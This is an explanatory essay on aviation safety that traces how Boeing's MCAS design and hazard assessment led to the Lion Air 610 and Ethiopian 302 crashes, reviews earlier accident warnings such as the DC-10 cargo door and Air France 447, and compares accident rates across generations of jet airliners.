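The casing around a jet engine, the nacelle, produces lift when it meets the air at a steep angle. The MAX's nacelles were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward, so their lift acted ahead of the aircraft's centre of gravity and tended to raise the nose. The effect grew with the angle of attack. In a tight turn, the control column could therefore become lighter when it should have become heavier, which made it easier for the pilot to pull too far and stall.

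US rules require the pilot's pull to keep increasing in such manoeuvres. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) on the Lion Air crash, by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), says Boeing's early tests and analysis suggested the new engines would cause problems with two of these rules. Boeing adjusted the aerodynamics and added MCAS, which pushed the nose down at large angles of attack so that the pilot had to pull harder to continue the manoeuvre. According to KNKT, another reason for MCAS was that Boeing wanted to avoid simulator training.

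*Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (FAA Technical Advisory Board, 2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which on earlier 737s moved the tailplane to help hold a steady speed. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

### How MCAS grew

In 2012 Boeing planned for MCAS to move the tailplane by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a total range of about 17. According to accounts of this early version, MCAS was a high-speed function that activated only when both the angle of attack and the load factor were high, so one faulty angle-of-attack sensor could not have activated it.

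In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall. The force from a given tailplane movement falls with the square of the airspeed, so at half the speed the tailplane must move about four times as far to produce the same force. Boeing set the new limit on tailplane movement at 2.5 degrees at low speed, falling to 0.65 degrees at high speed. KNKT's list of inputs to the final version of MCAS includes angle of attack, speed and flap position, but not load factor.

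The MAX had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose and two flight-control computers, each using the sensor on its own side. Only one computer ran MCAS on any flight, and the two alternated between flights. MCAS therefore relied on a single sensor, even though a second was available for comparison.

Boeing also had to disable an old safeguard whenever MCAS was active. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column interrupted any electrical command to trim the nose down, but MCAS had to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling. Pilots could still stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on their control wheels, or cut power to the tailplane's motor with two switches between the seats.

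### The hazard rating

In late 2012, Boeing used pilots in a full-motion simulator to assess the danger of an unwanted MCAS activation. The two main cases were MCAS moving the tailplane to its limit of 0.6 degrees and the tailplane moving for three seconds. Boeing also considered a failure that lasted until the pilot responded, and judged this no worse than the three-second case. It rated these failures "major" in normal flight.

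The rating depended on assumptions about how quickly pilots would react. Boeing expected them to notice the turning trim wheel, the changing flight path or the heavier control column, pull back immediately and trim away the remaining force. If the tailplane kept moving, Boeing expected them to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and cut power to the trim motor. The weakness in these assumptions went beyond the MAX, since, according to KNKT, Boeing used them for all its models and they were consistent with FAA guidance.

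In the simulator, engineers moved the tailplane directly instead of reproducing a fault that could activate MCAS. A false angle-of-attack reading would also have set off a stall warning and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. The simulator crews had none of these distractions, so their reactions were poor evidence of what an airline crew would do.

When Boeing quadrupled the limit on MCAS's stabilizer movement at low speed in 2016, it kept the same overall hazard rating. Pilots tested the larger movement at low speed, and Boeing rated it only "minor". The high-speed case had seemed more serious in 2012, and its limit had barely changed, so engineers relied on the 2012 result. They did not repeat the three-second test at low speed because they expected a three-second movement to be less serious than a movement to the full limit.

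This reasoning was sound for a single MCAS activation on an aircraft in trim. Boeing's two main cases both started with the aircraft in trim, but neither covered repeated activations. The "major" rating also made it easier to justify relying on one sensor. If Boeing had rated the failure catastrophic, the rule against single points of failure would have forbidden the design.

### How repeated activations add up

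When a pilot used the electric trim switches, MCAS stopped and then reset after five seconds. If the sensor still showed a large angle of attack, MCAS activated again. Boeing assumed that pilots would have returned the tailplane to its proper position by then. MCAS moved the tailplane by a set amount regardless of its current position (FAA, 2020).

Pilots measure the tailplane's position in trim units, each equal to one degree, with lower numbers meaning more nose-down. If the tailplane starts at *T*₀, each activation lowers it by *d* and the pilot restores *r*, its position after *n* rounds is:

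*T*₀ − *n*(*d* − *r*)

Suppose the aircraft is in trim with the tailplane at 5.5 units. Each MCAS activation lowers the setting by 2.5 units, and the pilot then restores 1.5. After four rounds the tailplane is at 1.5 units, and a fifth activation would drive it to the end of its range. A pilot who restored the full 2.5 units each time could keep flying.

The pilot can make up for a small trim error by pulling on the column, which moves the elevators. As the error grows, the pilot has to pull harder, until the elevators can no longer hold the nose up.

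### Lion Air 610

The Lion Air aircraft had shown faulty speed and height readings for several days. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced its left angle-of-attack sensor with a used one that had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair and read about 21 degrees too high. The engineer said the sensor had passed an installation test, but the photographs he supplied as evidence were not of the accident aircraft. KNKT could not confirm his result, and later tests suggested that the procedure should have revealed the error. That night, before the accident flight, another crew flew the aircraft to Jakarta with the miscalibrated sensor.

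Flight 610 took off from Jakarta at 06:20 the next morning. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, a motor that vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, started and kept running for most of the flight. The two pilots' displays showed different speeds and altitudes. The MAX should also have alerted them that the angle-of-attack sensors were giving different readings, but a software mistake had disabled that alert on aircraft without an optional indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

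At 06:22:33 the flaps finished retracting, and over about 10 seconds the automatic trim moved the tailplane from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed the nose up and ordered the flaps extended again. The aircraft lost about 600 feet, but extending the flaps disabled MCAS. The flaps later retracted a second time, with no discussion of it on the cockpit recording, and MCAS resumed at 06:25:27.

Over the next five minutes, MCAS activated 21 times. The captain countered it with the trim switches and mostly kept the tailplane at 5 units or higher. The first officer was finding and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which addressed the false readings but not the moving tailplane. The captain never told him how often he had to trim.

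At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take control. The first officer made much shorter trim inputs than the captain had, and in less than a minute he lost control of the tailplane.

| MCAS activation | Tailplane position afterwards | First officer's next trim input | Position after that input | Pull on his column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 06:31:00, for 8 seconds | 3.4, down from 5.4 | 1 second | 3.5 | Not given |
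| 06:31:15, for 3 seconds | 2.9, after a further 1-second trim input | 4 seconds | 3.4 | 65 lb |
| 06:31:27, for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 2 seconds | 1.3 | 82 lb |
| 06:31:43, for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 2 seconds | Not given | 93 lb |

Over these four activations, the tailplane moved about 5.7 units nose-down, and the first officer recovered only about 0.6. By the end, he was pulling with more than 75 pounds of force, the most the rules permit in certification tests, even for brief two-handed use. The aircraft was falling at more than 10,000 feet per minute, and the recordings ended at about 06:31:55.

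KNKT thought the captain's failure to describe the problem had made it harder for the first officer to control the aircraft. Lion Air's manual did not require a pilot to describe a problem when handing over control. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) notes that the investigators listed nine contributing factors, so they did not attribute the crash to MCAS alone.

### Ethiopian 302

On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive requiring MAX crews to follow a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser. Regulators in other countries, including Ethiopia, also ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions but did not require formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

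The captain of Ethiopian 302 had 8,122 flying hours, including 103 on the MAX. The first officer had 361 flying hours in total. *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), by Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau, gives the sequence of events. The times here are local.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 08:38:44 | Just after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading jumped, soon reaching 74.5 degrees, while the right sensor showed about 15. The captain's stick shaker started. |
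| 08:39:23 | The autopilot engaged on the third attempt. It disconnected itself about half a minute later. |
| 08:40:00 | With the flaps up, MCAS moved the tailplane from 4.6 units to 2.1 in nine seconds. The captain trimmed for two seconds and recovered 0.2. |
| 08:40:22 | MCAS activated again. The captain interrupted it and trimmed for nine seconds, which brought the tailplane back to 2.3. |
| 08:40:38 | At the first officer's suggestion, the crew cut the power to the tailplane's motor. A third MCAS command had no effect. |
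| 08:41:21 | The aircraft passed its speed limit of 340 knots, and the overspeed warning sounded. |
| 08:41:47 | The captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer tried to move it by hand and reported that he could not. |
| 08:43:11 | The crew had restored the power. They made two brief trim inputs. |
| 08:43:21 | MCAS activated for the last time and moved the tailplane from 2.3 units to 1.0. |
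| 08:43:44 | The recordings stopped, with the aircraft diving at about 500 knots. |

Cutting power to the trim motor was the right way to stop MCAS, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim. The tailplane stayed at 2.3 units, half its setting before MCAS first activated. For the next two and a half minutes, the crew had to pull on the column with an average force of 94 pounds.

The manual trim wheels could still move the tailplane, but at the aircraft's high speed, air loads probably made the wheels too hard to turn. For a given tailplane position, the load grows with the square of the airspeed, so it is more than twice as large at 367 knots as at 250.

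The false sensor reading also contributed to the high speed. The aircraft's computers detected a large difference between the left and right airspeed readings and stopped sending valid commands to the automatic throttle. The crew received no explicit alert of this, and the engines stayed near take-off power. The captain's display also showed a speed lower than the aircraft's actual speed.

### The dispute over the crew

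Ethiopian investigators concluded that false sensor data had set off repeated MCAS commands, which caused the crash. They called the activation "unrecoverable" in their statement of probable cause, as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. The NTSB disagreed, arguing in comments quoted by Aviation Week that "appropriate crew management of the event" under existing procedures would have allowed the pilots to recover.

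The Ethiopian bureau left these comments out of its final report, so the NTSB (2022) published them itself. France's BEA, which had helped read the flight recorders, also questioned the findings and proposed changes, according to Key.Aero. Flightradar24's *Ethiopian ET302 final report released, NTSB and BEA issue comments* calls it highly unusual for the two agencies to publish separate comments.

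The recorded data support part of the NTSB's case. The Lion Air captain had kept control through 21 MCAS activations by using the trim switches. The Ethiopian captain used the same switches for only two seconds after the first activation, and the crew cut power to the electric trim before returning the tailplane to its normal position. They also left the thrust high as the speed rose. More trim correction and less thrust early on might well have saved the aircraft, so "unrecoverable" is too strong a word for the first activations.

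But the crew had correctly identified the tailplane as the problem within 40 seconds of the first activation, while dealing with a false stall warning, conflicting airspeed readings and warnings that they were too close to the ground. The design still required them to take several more steps quickly and correctly. Recovery was possible, as the NTSB argued, but that does not mean Boeing could safely depend on it.

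### An old error in a new setting

The most basic mistake, a single point of failure, was familiar. False angle-of-attack data had already caused the dives on Qantas 72, and at Nagoya an autopilot had moved the tailplane against the pilot's efforts. Boeing's assessment relied on pilots identifying a fault quickly, as had the assessment of lost airspeed on the A330 before Air France 447.

MCAS responded to pilots in a less familiar way. When they corrected it with the trim switches, they also reset it to activate again. Pulling back on the column interrupted nose-down trim on older 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. A single false sensor reading also both triggered MCAS and set off misleading warnings, which led the Lion Air first officer to spend minutes on a checklist for a different problem.

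The crashes involved no unknown physical effect, and engineers could have found the danger by feeding a false sensor reading into the simulator and letting MCAS activate repeatedly with an unsuspecting crew. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Its verdict was harsher than the accident investigators', but the hazard assessment supports its finding about faulty assumptions.

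### The redesign and return to service

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, after satellite tracking data and evidence from the wreckage suggested a link between the crashes. Boeing redesigned MCAS to activate only if both angle-of-attack sensors agreed. The computers can detect a disagreement between the two sensors, though they cannot always identify which one is wrong.

Both sensors could still read too high for the same reason, such as a repair mistake made on both, so the redesign also limited what MCAS could do with false data. It can now activate only once when the angle of attack becomes too large, and not again until the angle has fallen. MCAS must also leave the pilot enough elevator movement to control the aircraft with the column.

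The FAA and Boeing then looked beyond MCAS and found an extremely unlikely computer failure that could also move the tailplane and require a quick response from the crew. Boeing added a monitor that compares the two flight-control computers' trim commands and stops erroneous ones. The FAA now required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the tailplane's control system. This removed the assumption, central to the original hazard rating, that the crew would respond quickly.

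Boeing made the angle-of-attack disagreement alert work on every MAX and revised or added eight emergency procedures. Pilots had to complete new training, including simulator sessions. The manufacturer of the angle-of-attack sensors added an independent check to its repair instructions, and airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft before returning it to service.

More than 40 FAA engineers, inspectors, pilots and support staff worked full-time on the review, which took over 60,000 hours of work. On 18 November 2020, the agency cleared the modified MAX to fly again, 20 months after grounding it. Regulators in other countries made their own assessments, so the aircraft returned to service there at different times.

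## Warnings before the accidents and what became of them

A precursor is an earlier, less harmful event that shares the cause of a later accident. When BOAC returned the Comet to service in March 1954, nobody knew why one had broken up off Elba. Several later accidents, by contrast, had known precursors. Other crews had survived the same fault, and in some cases engineers had designed the repair before the crash.

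### The DC-10 cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a wide-body jet that entered service in 1971, had cargo doors that opened outwards, so cabin pressure pushed against the latches. An electric motor closed the latches, and a baggage handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins into place and shut a small vent. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins should have jammed and left the vent open, and the cabin would not have pressurised. But the linkage could bend, so a handler who pushed hard enough could close both the handle and the vent on a door that was not fully latched.

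On 12 June 1972 the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 burst open near Windsor, Ontario. The hold lost pressure at once, and the cabin floor had too few vents to equalise the pressure above and below it. Even a 4 psi difference puts 576 pounds on every square foot of floor. Part of the floor collapsed onto the control cables that ran to the tail. The captain had practised in a simulator how to steer with the engines, and he landed at Detroit with all 67 people aboard alive.

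Within a month the NTSB recommended vents in the floor and a lock that nobody could force shut while the latches were open. FAA staff drafted a mandatory directive, but the agency's head, John Shaffer, let the manufacturer handle the door through service bulletins, which airlines could follow at their own pace. Dan Applegate, an engineer at Convair, the subcontractor that built the fuselage, warned in a memo that June that more doors would inevitably open over the next twenty years and that this would usually cause the loss of the aircraft. His superiors did not send the memo to McDonnell Douglas, partly because Convair might have had to pay for the changes.

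On 3 March 1974 the same type of door opened on a Turkish Airlines DC-10 soon after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the crew lost control of the tail, and all 346 people aboard died. Factory records showed that workers had modified the door after Windsor, but they had not fitted an essential part. The FAA made a redesigned lock compulsory only after this crash, and later required stronger or better-vented floors on wide-body jets.

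### A near miss that stayed inside one airline

TWA flight 514, a Boeing 727, hit a mountain west of Washington on 1 December 1974, killing all 92 people aboard. A controller had cleared it to approach Dulles airport while it was still about 44 miles away. The crew took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet, the lowest height shown for the last part of the approach. The controller assumed the pilots would stay above the terrain until they reached that part.

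About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. They told United, which had just started an internal reporting scheme. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn TWA's.

The aircraft used no new technology, but the crash changed how aviation collects warnings. In 1975 the FAA opened a reporting programme that offered pilots limited immunity from penalties. Many pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA removes names before passing reports on.

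The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 from pilots, controllers, mechanics and others, according to the National Academies, which call it the model for many later schemes. Anyone can search the published reports. Because names are removed, analysts find it hard to investigate a particular incident. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of reports about a problem does not measure how often it happens.

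Pilots can report only what they notice. Flight recorders capture some of what pilots miss, but a recorder may log the autopilot's mode without the button presses, so analysts cannot tell whether the pilot or the automation changed the mode. The inquiry into the A320 crash at Bangalore lacked this kind of information.

### Autopilot conflicts before Nagoya

Japan's investigators found three earlier cases of the conflict between pilot and autopilot that destroyed the China Airlines A300 at Nagoya in 1994. In 1985, 1989 and 1991, pilots of A300s or the related A310 had pushed against an autopilot that was moving the tailplane the other way. In the most alarming case, near Moscow in February 1991, an Interflug A310 pitched up almost vertically and stalled several times before its crew recovered.

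In June 1993 Airbus offered airlines a software change that would disconnect the autopilot if the pilot pushed hard on the column during a go-around. Airbus labelled the change "recommended", and China Airlines decided to install it when the computers next needed repair. The aircraft that crashed ten months later still had the old software. The French authorities made the change compulsory after the accident.

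China Airlines' decision was reasonable if the label reflected the danger. Airbus had already told pilots in its manuals not to work against the autopilot, and the crews in all three earlier incidents had landed safely.

### Iced probes before Air France 447

In 2001 the French regulator ordered airlines to replace the A330's pitot probes because of icing, but the new probes iced up too. The BEA reported 32 cases between November 2003 and August 2009 in which ice had probably blocked at least two probes on an A330 or A340. Twenty-six involved the Thales model fitted to the aircraft that flew as Air France 447. Twenty-one of the 32 cases occurred between January 2008 and the end of July 2009, a period that includes the two months after the crash.

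Air France had its first such incidents in May 2008 and asked Airbus about them. Airbus suspected ice crystals, but said that Thales had designed its newer probe to cope with heavy rain and had not shown that it would resist ice. The airline therefore fitted the newer probe to its long-haul aircraft only when an old one failed. EASA also knew of the incidents but did not think a compulsory change was justified. In April 2009, after laboratory tests suggested that the newer probe did better in ice, Air France decided to replace all the old ones. The first batch arrived on 26 May. Mechanics modified the first aircraft on 30 May, and Flight 447 left Rio the next evening with the old probes still fitted.

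A faster programme might not have saved the aircraft, because two of the 32 cases involved the newer Thales probe. After the crash, EASA ordered airlines to fit at least two probes from another manufacturer, Goodrich.

The safe outcomes also encouraged delay, but the 13 recoveries that the BEA studied were too few to show that the risk was low. By the rule of three, they are compatible with a chance of losing the aircraft as high as about one in five per incident.

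### The night before Lion Air 610

On the evening of 28 October 2018, the Lion Air 737 MAX that crashed the next morning flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot was in the cockpit with the crew. The captain's stick shaker started at take-off, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain cut power to the tailplane's motor, restored it, and cut it again when the trouble returned. The crew then trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight.

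In the maintenance log, the captain wrote that the speed and altitude readings disagreed and that a warning light for the control-feel system had come on. He left out the stick shaker and the switches that had saved the aircraft. Engineers in Jakarta responded sensibly to the faults in the log. They flushed the air-data lines, cleaned an electrical connector, ran ground tests and released the aircraft.

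The captain also sent the airline an electronic report that the speed trim system was running in the wrong direction, apparently because of the difference in speeds. MCAS was part of that system, but the pilots had never heard of MCAS, so they described its behaviour as a fault in the system they knew. Nobody at Lion Air assessed the report before the aircraft left again. KNKT considered the flight a serious incident that should have led to an investigation.

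Boeing had earlier warnings from its own staff. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". In its guidance, the FAA expected pilots to respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the test in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the company had told the FAA. In June 2016 a Boeing employee wrote that a pilot might fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", which is close to what happened on Lion Air 610. Colleagues concluded that repeated activations were no worse than a single one.

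### The FAA's estimate of 15 crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued the emergency directive on the runaway-stabiliser procedure. Its staff had removed the only mention of MCAS from the draft, reasoning that an unfamiliar name might confuse pilots in an emergency. Boeing described the system to airlines three days later. On 27 November a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots' union that a software fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish".

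On 3 December the FAA estimated how many MAX aircraft would crash without a fix. It used its standard method, which National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) describes as a product of three terms:

fleet risk = expected number of failures × chance that a failure leads to an accident × severity

The expected number of failures is the hours the fleet has left to fly multiplied by the failure rate. For the MAX, the FAA assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft with a life of 30 years. It also assumed that one crew in 100 would fail to respond properly to an unwanted MCAS activation, and that a crash would kill everyone aboard and a few people on the ground. It estimated 15.4 fatal crashes and 2,921 deaths, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. At one crash per 100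 activations, the FAA must have expected roughly 1,500 sensor failures that would set off MCAS.

Spread evenly over 30 years, 15.4 crashes means one every 23 months, or about 711 days. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives the fleet's life as about 45 years, which would stretch the interval to almost three years. The Ethiopian crash came 132 days after Lion Air's. If crashes occur at random once every 711 days on average, the chance of one within 132 days is:

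1 − e^(−132/711) ≈ 17%

For the full fleet of 4,800 aircraft that the FAA's estimate assumed, a second crash within 132 days would be bad luck, but unremarkable. The estimate looks worse against the actual fleet. Airlines had only 387 MAX aircraft by March 2019, and about 150 of those had arrived since the Lion Air crash. The FAA's figures imply one crash per 9,350 years of flying by a single aircraft (4,800 × 30 ÷ 15.4), or one in about 24 years for a fleet of 387. Between the two accidents the fleet averaged some 310 aircraft, so by that estimate the chance of a second crash in those 132 days was about 1.2 per cent.

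The same arithmetic may explain why the FAA let the MAX keep flying. The agency expected Boeing's fix by July 2019, and under its own assumptions the risk of a crash before then was only about 3 per cent.

The weakest assumption was about how often pilots would fail to recover. By December 2018 two crews were known to have faced the fault, and one had lost the aircraft. KNKT had described both flights in a preliminary report five days before the FAA's estimate. After the Ethiopian crash, two of three crews had lost their aircraft. These cases cannot give a reliable rate, because there are only three and one of them prompted the analysis. But if half of all crews had failed to recover and the rest of the calculation had been right, a fleet of 387 aircraft would have had a crash about every six months.

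The FAA's directive did not mention MCAS, the system that was pushing the Ethiopian aircraft's nose down. The FAA could still argue that the directive left later crews better prepared than Lion Air's had been, since the Ethiopian crew did use the cutout switches.

Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, recalled asking several agency pilots how often crews would mishandle a different failure. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100. He told The Columbian that the method "takes something that's really qualitative and makes it look quantitative". A spokesman quoted in ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* said that such analyses tend to overstate risk because they use the most conservative approach, but in this case the estimate was probably far too low.

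Even so, the estimate was alarming. A result above 0.02 expected crashes requires the FAA to order some corrective action, and 15.4 is 770 times that. The Hill's *FAA review cited high risk of Boeing 737 Max crashes* quotes an FAA spokesperson as saying that the unsafe condition had been clear "from the beginning". It was unclear whether the directive was enough while Boeing worked on the software. Only the head of the FAA can ground an aircraft, and no fixed threshold determines when. The National Academies agreed that engineers should not have one, but wanted the agency's leaders to see and understand such results. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's top safety official, told the House committee's staff that he did not know the details of the analysis. In February 2019 he and his colleagues had told two congressmen that Lion Air 610 was a "one-off".

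The National Academies' panel asked to discuss the MAX calculation, and the FAA declined. The panel found only one recognised expert in the method at the agency. Its 13 recommendations include outside review, measured data on how crews respond, and a way to show how uncertain the result is. The transport department's inspector general later concluded that the FAA had followed its procedures after the crashes but lacked data on pilots' reactions, according to HSToday. MARPA's *FAA Publishes Risk Assessment Guidance for Public Comment* (2025) reports that the FAA released a draft of a revised handbook in 2025.

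### Why the warnings failed

| Warning | Later accident | Time between | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10 door opens near Windsor, 1972 | Turkish Airlines, Paris, 1974 | 21 months | Understood, fixed too slowly |
| United crew nearly hits a mountain, 1974 | TWA 514, 1974 | About 6 weeks | Not reported beyond the airline |
| Pilots fight autopilots, 1985 to 1991 | China Airlines, Nagoya, 1994 | 3 years from the last case | Understood, fixed too slowly |
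| Air France's first airspeed losses, 2008 | Air France 447, 2009 | About 12 months | Understood in part, fixed too slowly |
| Boeing pilot's slow response in a simulator, 2012 | Lion Air 610, 2018 | 6 years | Apparently not reported to the FAA |
| Lion Air crew survives MCAS, 28 October 2018 | Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | Overnight | Reported, read as a known fault |
| Lion Air 610, 2018 | Ethiopian 302, 2019 | 132 days | Understood, fixed too slowly |

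Reporting schemes such as ASRS address cases in which a warning never reached the people who needed it. They would have helped less with the Lion Air flight of 28 October, because its crew did file a report. Logs and repair manuals list faults that engineers already know, so a new kind of failure is likely to be recorded as a familiar one. The risk of misreading a warning is therefore especially high when the technology is new.

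The most common failure in the table is a slow response, usually because manufacturers, airlines and regulators trusted people to contain the hazard in the meantime. After Windsor, the manufacturer gave baggage handlers a small window to check the locking pins. Airbus relied on pilots not to push against the autopilot, and Air France relied on its crews to apply the unreliable-airspeed procedure. In its directive on the MAX, the FAA relied on pilots to apply the runaway-stabiliser procedure. In each case the engineers knew a good deal about the machine but overestimated how reliably people would compensate for its faults.

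Manufacturers and regulators don't always delay. Airbus and EASA acted within a month of the JetBlue 1230 upset in 2025, though going back to older software is much cheaper than redesigning a door or replacing probes worldwide.

### Warnings that led nowhere

This list is biased because it starts from accidents. Investigators search a crashed aircraft's past for anything similar and usually find something, but nobody searches as hard through the past of aircraft that did not crash. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s that people who know an outcome judge it to have been more predictable than people who don't, even when he asked them to ignore what they knew. Applegate's memo was one engineer's opinion in 1972, though it now seems prophetic. Nobody has counted the equally worried memos about parts that never failed.

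After the Ethiopian crash, reporters searched ASRS and found complaints from American pilots whose MAX had pitched down just after they engaged the autopilot. MCAS could not have caused these pitch-downs, because it worked only with the autopilot off, so the complaints were not the missed precursors of the two crashes that they appeared to be.

Screening these reports is hard. Suppose that ten of the 106,000 reports ASRS received in 2023 described faults that would later cause a fatal accident. An analyst who recognised all ten, and wrongly flagged only 1 per cent of the rest, would flag about 1,070 reports, more than 99 per cent of them false alarms. Regulators could not ground aircraft on such evidence. High official estimates of fatal accidents can be ambiguous too. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that similar FAA analyses of other aircraft had predicted ten or fewer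 fatal accidents, which makes the MAX's figure the highest he knew of, but not wholly exceptional.

Choosing cases that ended in accidents also leaves out the warnings that helped prevent one. The FAA issues hundreds of airworthiness directives a year, many of them prompted by a crack or a faulty part that a mechanic found in time. If the repair works, no accident follows and nobody holds an inquiry. The cases in the table therefore cannot show what share of warnings aviation misses.

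Hindsight bias weakens some cases more than others. A single ambiguous log entry understandably meant little to the engineers in Jakarta that night. The delays after Windsor and Lion Air 610 are harder to excuse, because the NTSB's recommendations and the FAA's estimate were written without hindsight, before the second accident in each case.

One warning about the MAX remains unresolved. In 2023, smoke entered two of the aircraft after bird strikes damaged an engine on each. The transport department's inspector general found that the FAA had followed its policy but that "further assessment is warranted", according to AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue*. The inspector general also urged the agency to monitor how long a permanent fix would take to reach every MAX, since Boeing was still delivering the aircraft.

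## What accident rates show about each new generation

A precursor concerns one fault in one design, but accident rates combine every cause, so they can test whether each generation of jet ended up safer than the last and whether aircraft are riskier when they are new. There is good evidence that each generation ended up safer, although it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the technology. The evidence that aircraft are riskier when new is weaker, partly because the usual charts leave out the early years.

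### The record by generation

Airbus plots a ten-year average of each generation's yearly accident rates, but only for years when that generation makes more than a million flights. The curves for the two oldest generations therefore ended long ago. A hull loss is an aircraft destroyed or too badly damaged to be worth repairing.

| Generation | Fatal accidents per million flights | Hull losses per million flights | Date of figures |
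|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.45 | 4.48 | About 1981 |
| 2 | 1.11 | 3.24 | About 2008 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 2025 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 2025 |

Flying became safer overall between 1981 and 2025, so the table overstates how much the aircraft themselves improved safety. But the generations rank in the same order when compared in the same year. In 2015, the fatal accident rates for generations 2, 3 and 4 were 1.70, 0.20 and 0.10, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents 1958-2015*.

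Luck probably does not explain the gap between the fatal accident rates of generations 3 and 4. Generation 4 aircraft made 14 million flights in 2015 and 21 million in 2025, so allowing for the slump during the pandemic, they made very roughly 150 million in the decade. At 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, that is about six fatal accidents. Generation 3 aircraft had about 20 in a similar number of flights.

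Both rates also fell between 2015 and 2025, without any new generation of technology. Training, maintenance and air traffic control may all have helped.

The steady fall in accident rates from one generation to the next also depends on how the aircraft are grouped. The 2002 edition of Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* put early wide-body jets, such as the 747 and DC-10, in a generation of their own. From 1992 to 2001 they had 5.3 accidents of all kinds per million flights, compared with 2.8 for the generation before them. Airbus puts both groups in generation 2, so this reversal does not appear in its figures.

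### Fewer losses of control

Airbus finds that from 1958 to 2025, generation 4 had a 91 per cent lower rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents than generation 3. Generation 4 had made more than 293 million flights by the end of 2025, about 150 million of them in the last ten years, and had no fatal accident of this kind in that decade. The rule of three gives a 95 per cent upper limit of 0.02 per million flights for its true rate, compared with generation 3's rate of 0.06.

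Airbus credits envelope protection for generation 4's loss-of-control accident rate, which is only 9 per cent of generation 3's. Runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, were 60 per cent less frequent in generation 4. Better airlines and airports alone should have reduced both rates by about the same proportion. If the fall in excursions reflects everything except envelope protection, those other factors would have cut the loss-of-control rate to 40 per cent of generation 3's. Envelope protection could then account for the further fall to 9 per cent, a cut of more than three quarters. This comparison is crude, but it supports Airbus's explanation better than the overall accident rates do.

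Airbus's loss-of-control category leaves out accidents caused mainly by a system failure, so an accident in which new technology itself makes an aircraft uncontrollable may be counted in another category. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), which uses an industry classification, lists Lion Air 610 as a loss of control and Ethiopian 302 as a system failure, although MCAS pushed the nose down in both. The total fatal accident rate avoids this problem because it includes every category.

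### The aircraft or the airline

Airbus benefits commercially from a comparison by generation. Boeing has the opposite interest, and its figures by aircraft type show a much smaller gap. From entry into service through 2025, the A320 family (generation 4, excluding the A320neo) had 0.07 fatal hull losses per million flights, and the 737 NG (generation 3) had 0.08. The older 737 Classic, also in generation 3, had 0.27. A type's age and the airlines that fly it may therefore matter as much as its generation.

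Both 737 MAX crashes count toward generation 3 because the MAX lacks envelope protection. Generation 4's low rate therefore excludes some of the newest aircraft. Moving the two crashes to generation 4 would reduce the ratio of generation 3's fatal accident rate to generation 4's from about 3.5 to about 2.4.

New aircraft also tend to go to richer airlines, which fly between better-equipped airports. Barnett and Wang found that passengers' risk of dying in a crash was higher in some regions for every airline that flew there. According to Boeing, airlines based in Western and Central Africa had 11.63 hull losses per million flights from 2016 to 2025, while those based in North America, Central America and the Caribbean had 0.19. The African rate is based on only six losses, but it is about 60 times the other.

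A small share of flights in a high-risk region can therefore distort a comparison. Suppose two types are equally safe, but one makes 3 per cent of its flights at the African rate and the rest at the North American one. Its overall rate will be:

0.03 × 11.63 + 0.97 × 0.19 ≈ 0.53 per million

This is nearly three times the rate of a type that flies only in North America. Hull losses differ by a factor of 4.4 between generations 3 and 4, so where the aircraft fly could explain a good part of the gap. Counting hull losses also makes newer aircraft look safer, because an airline may scrap an old aircraft after damage that it would have repaired on a newer one.

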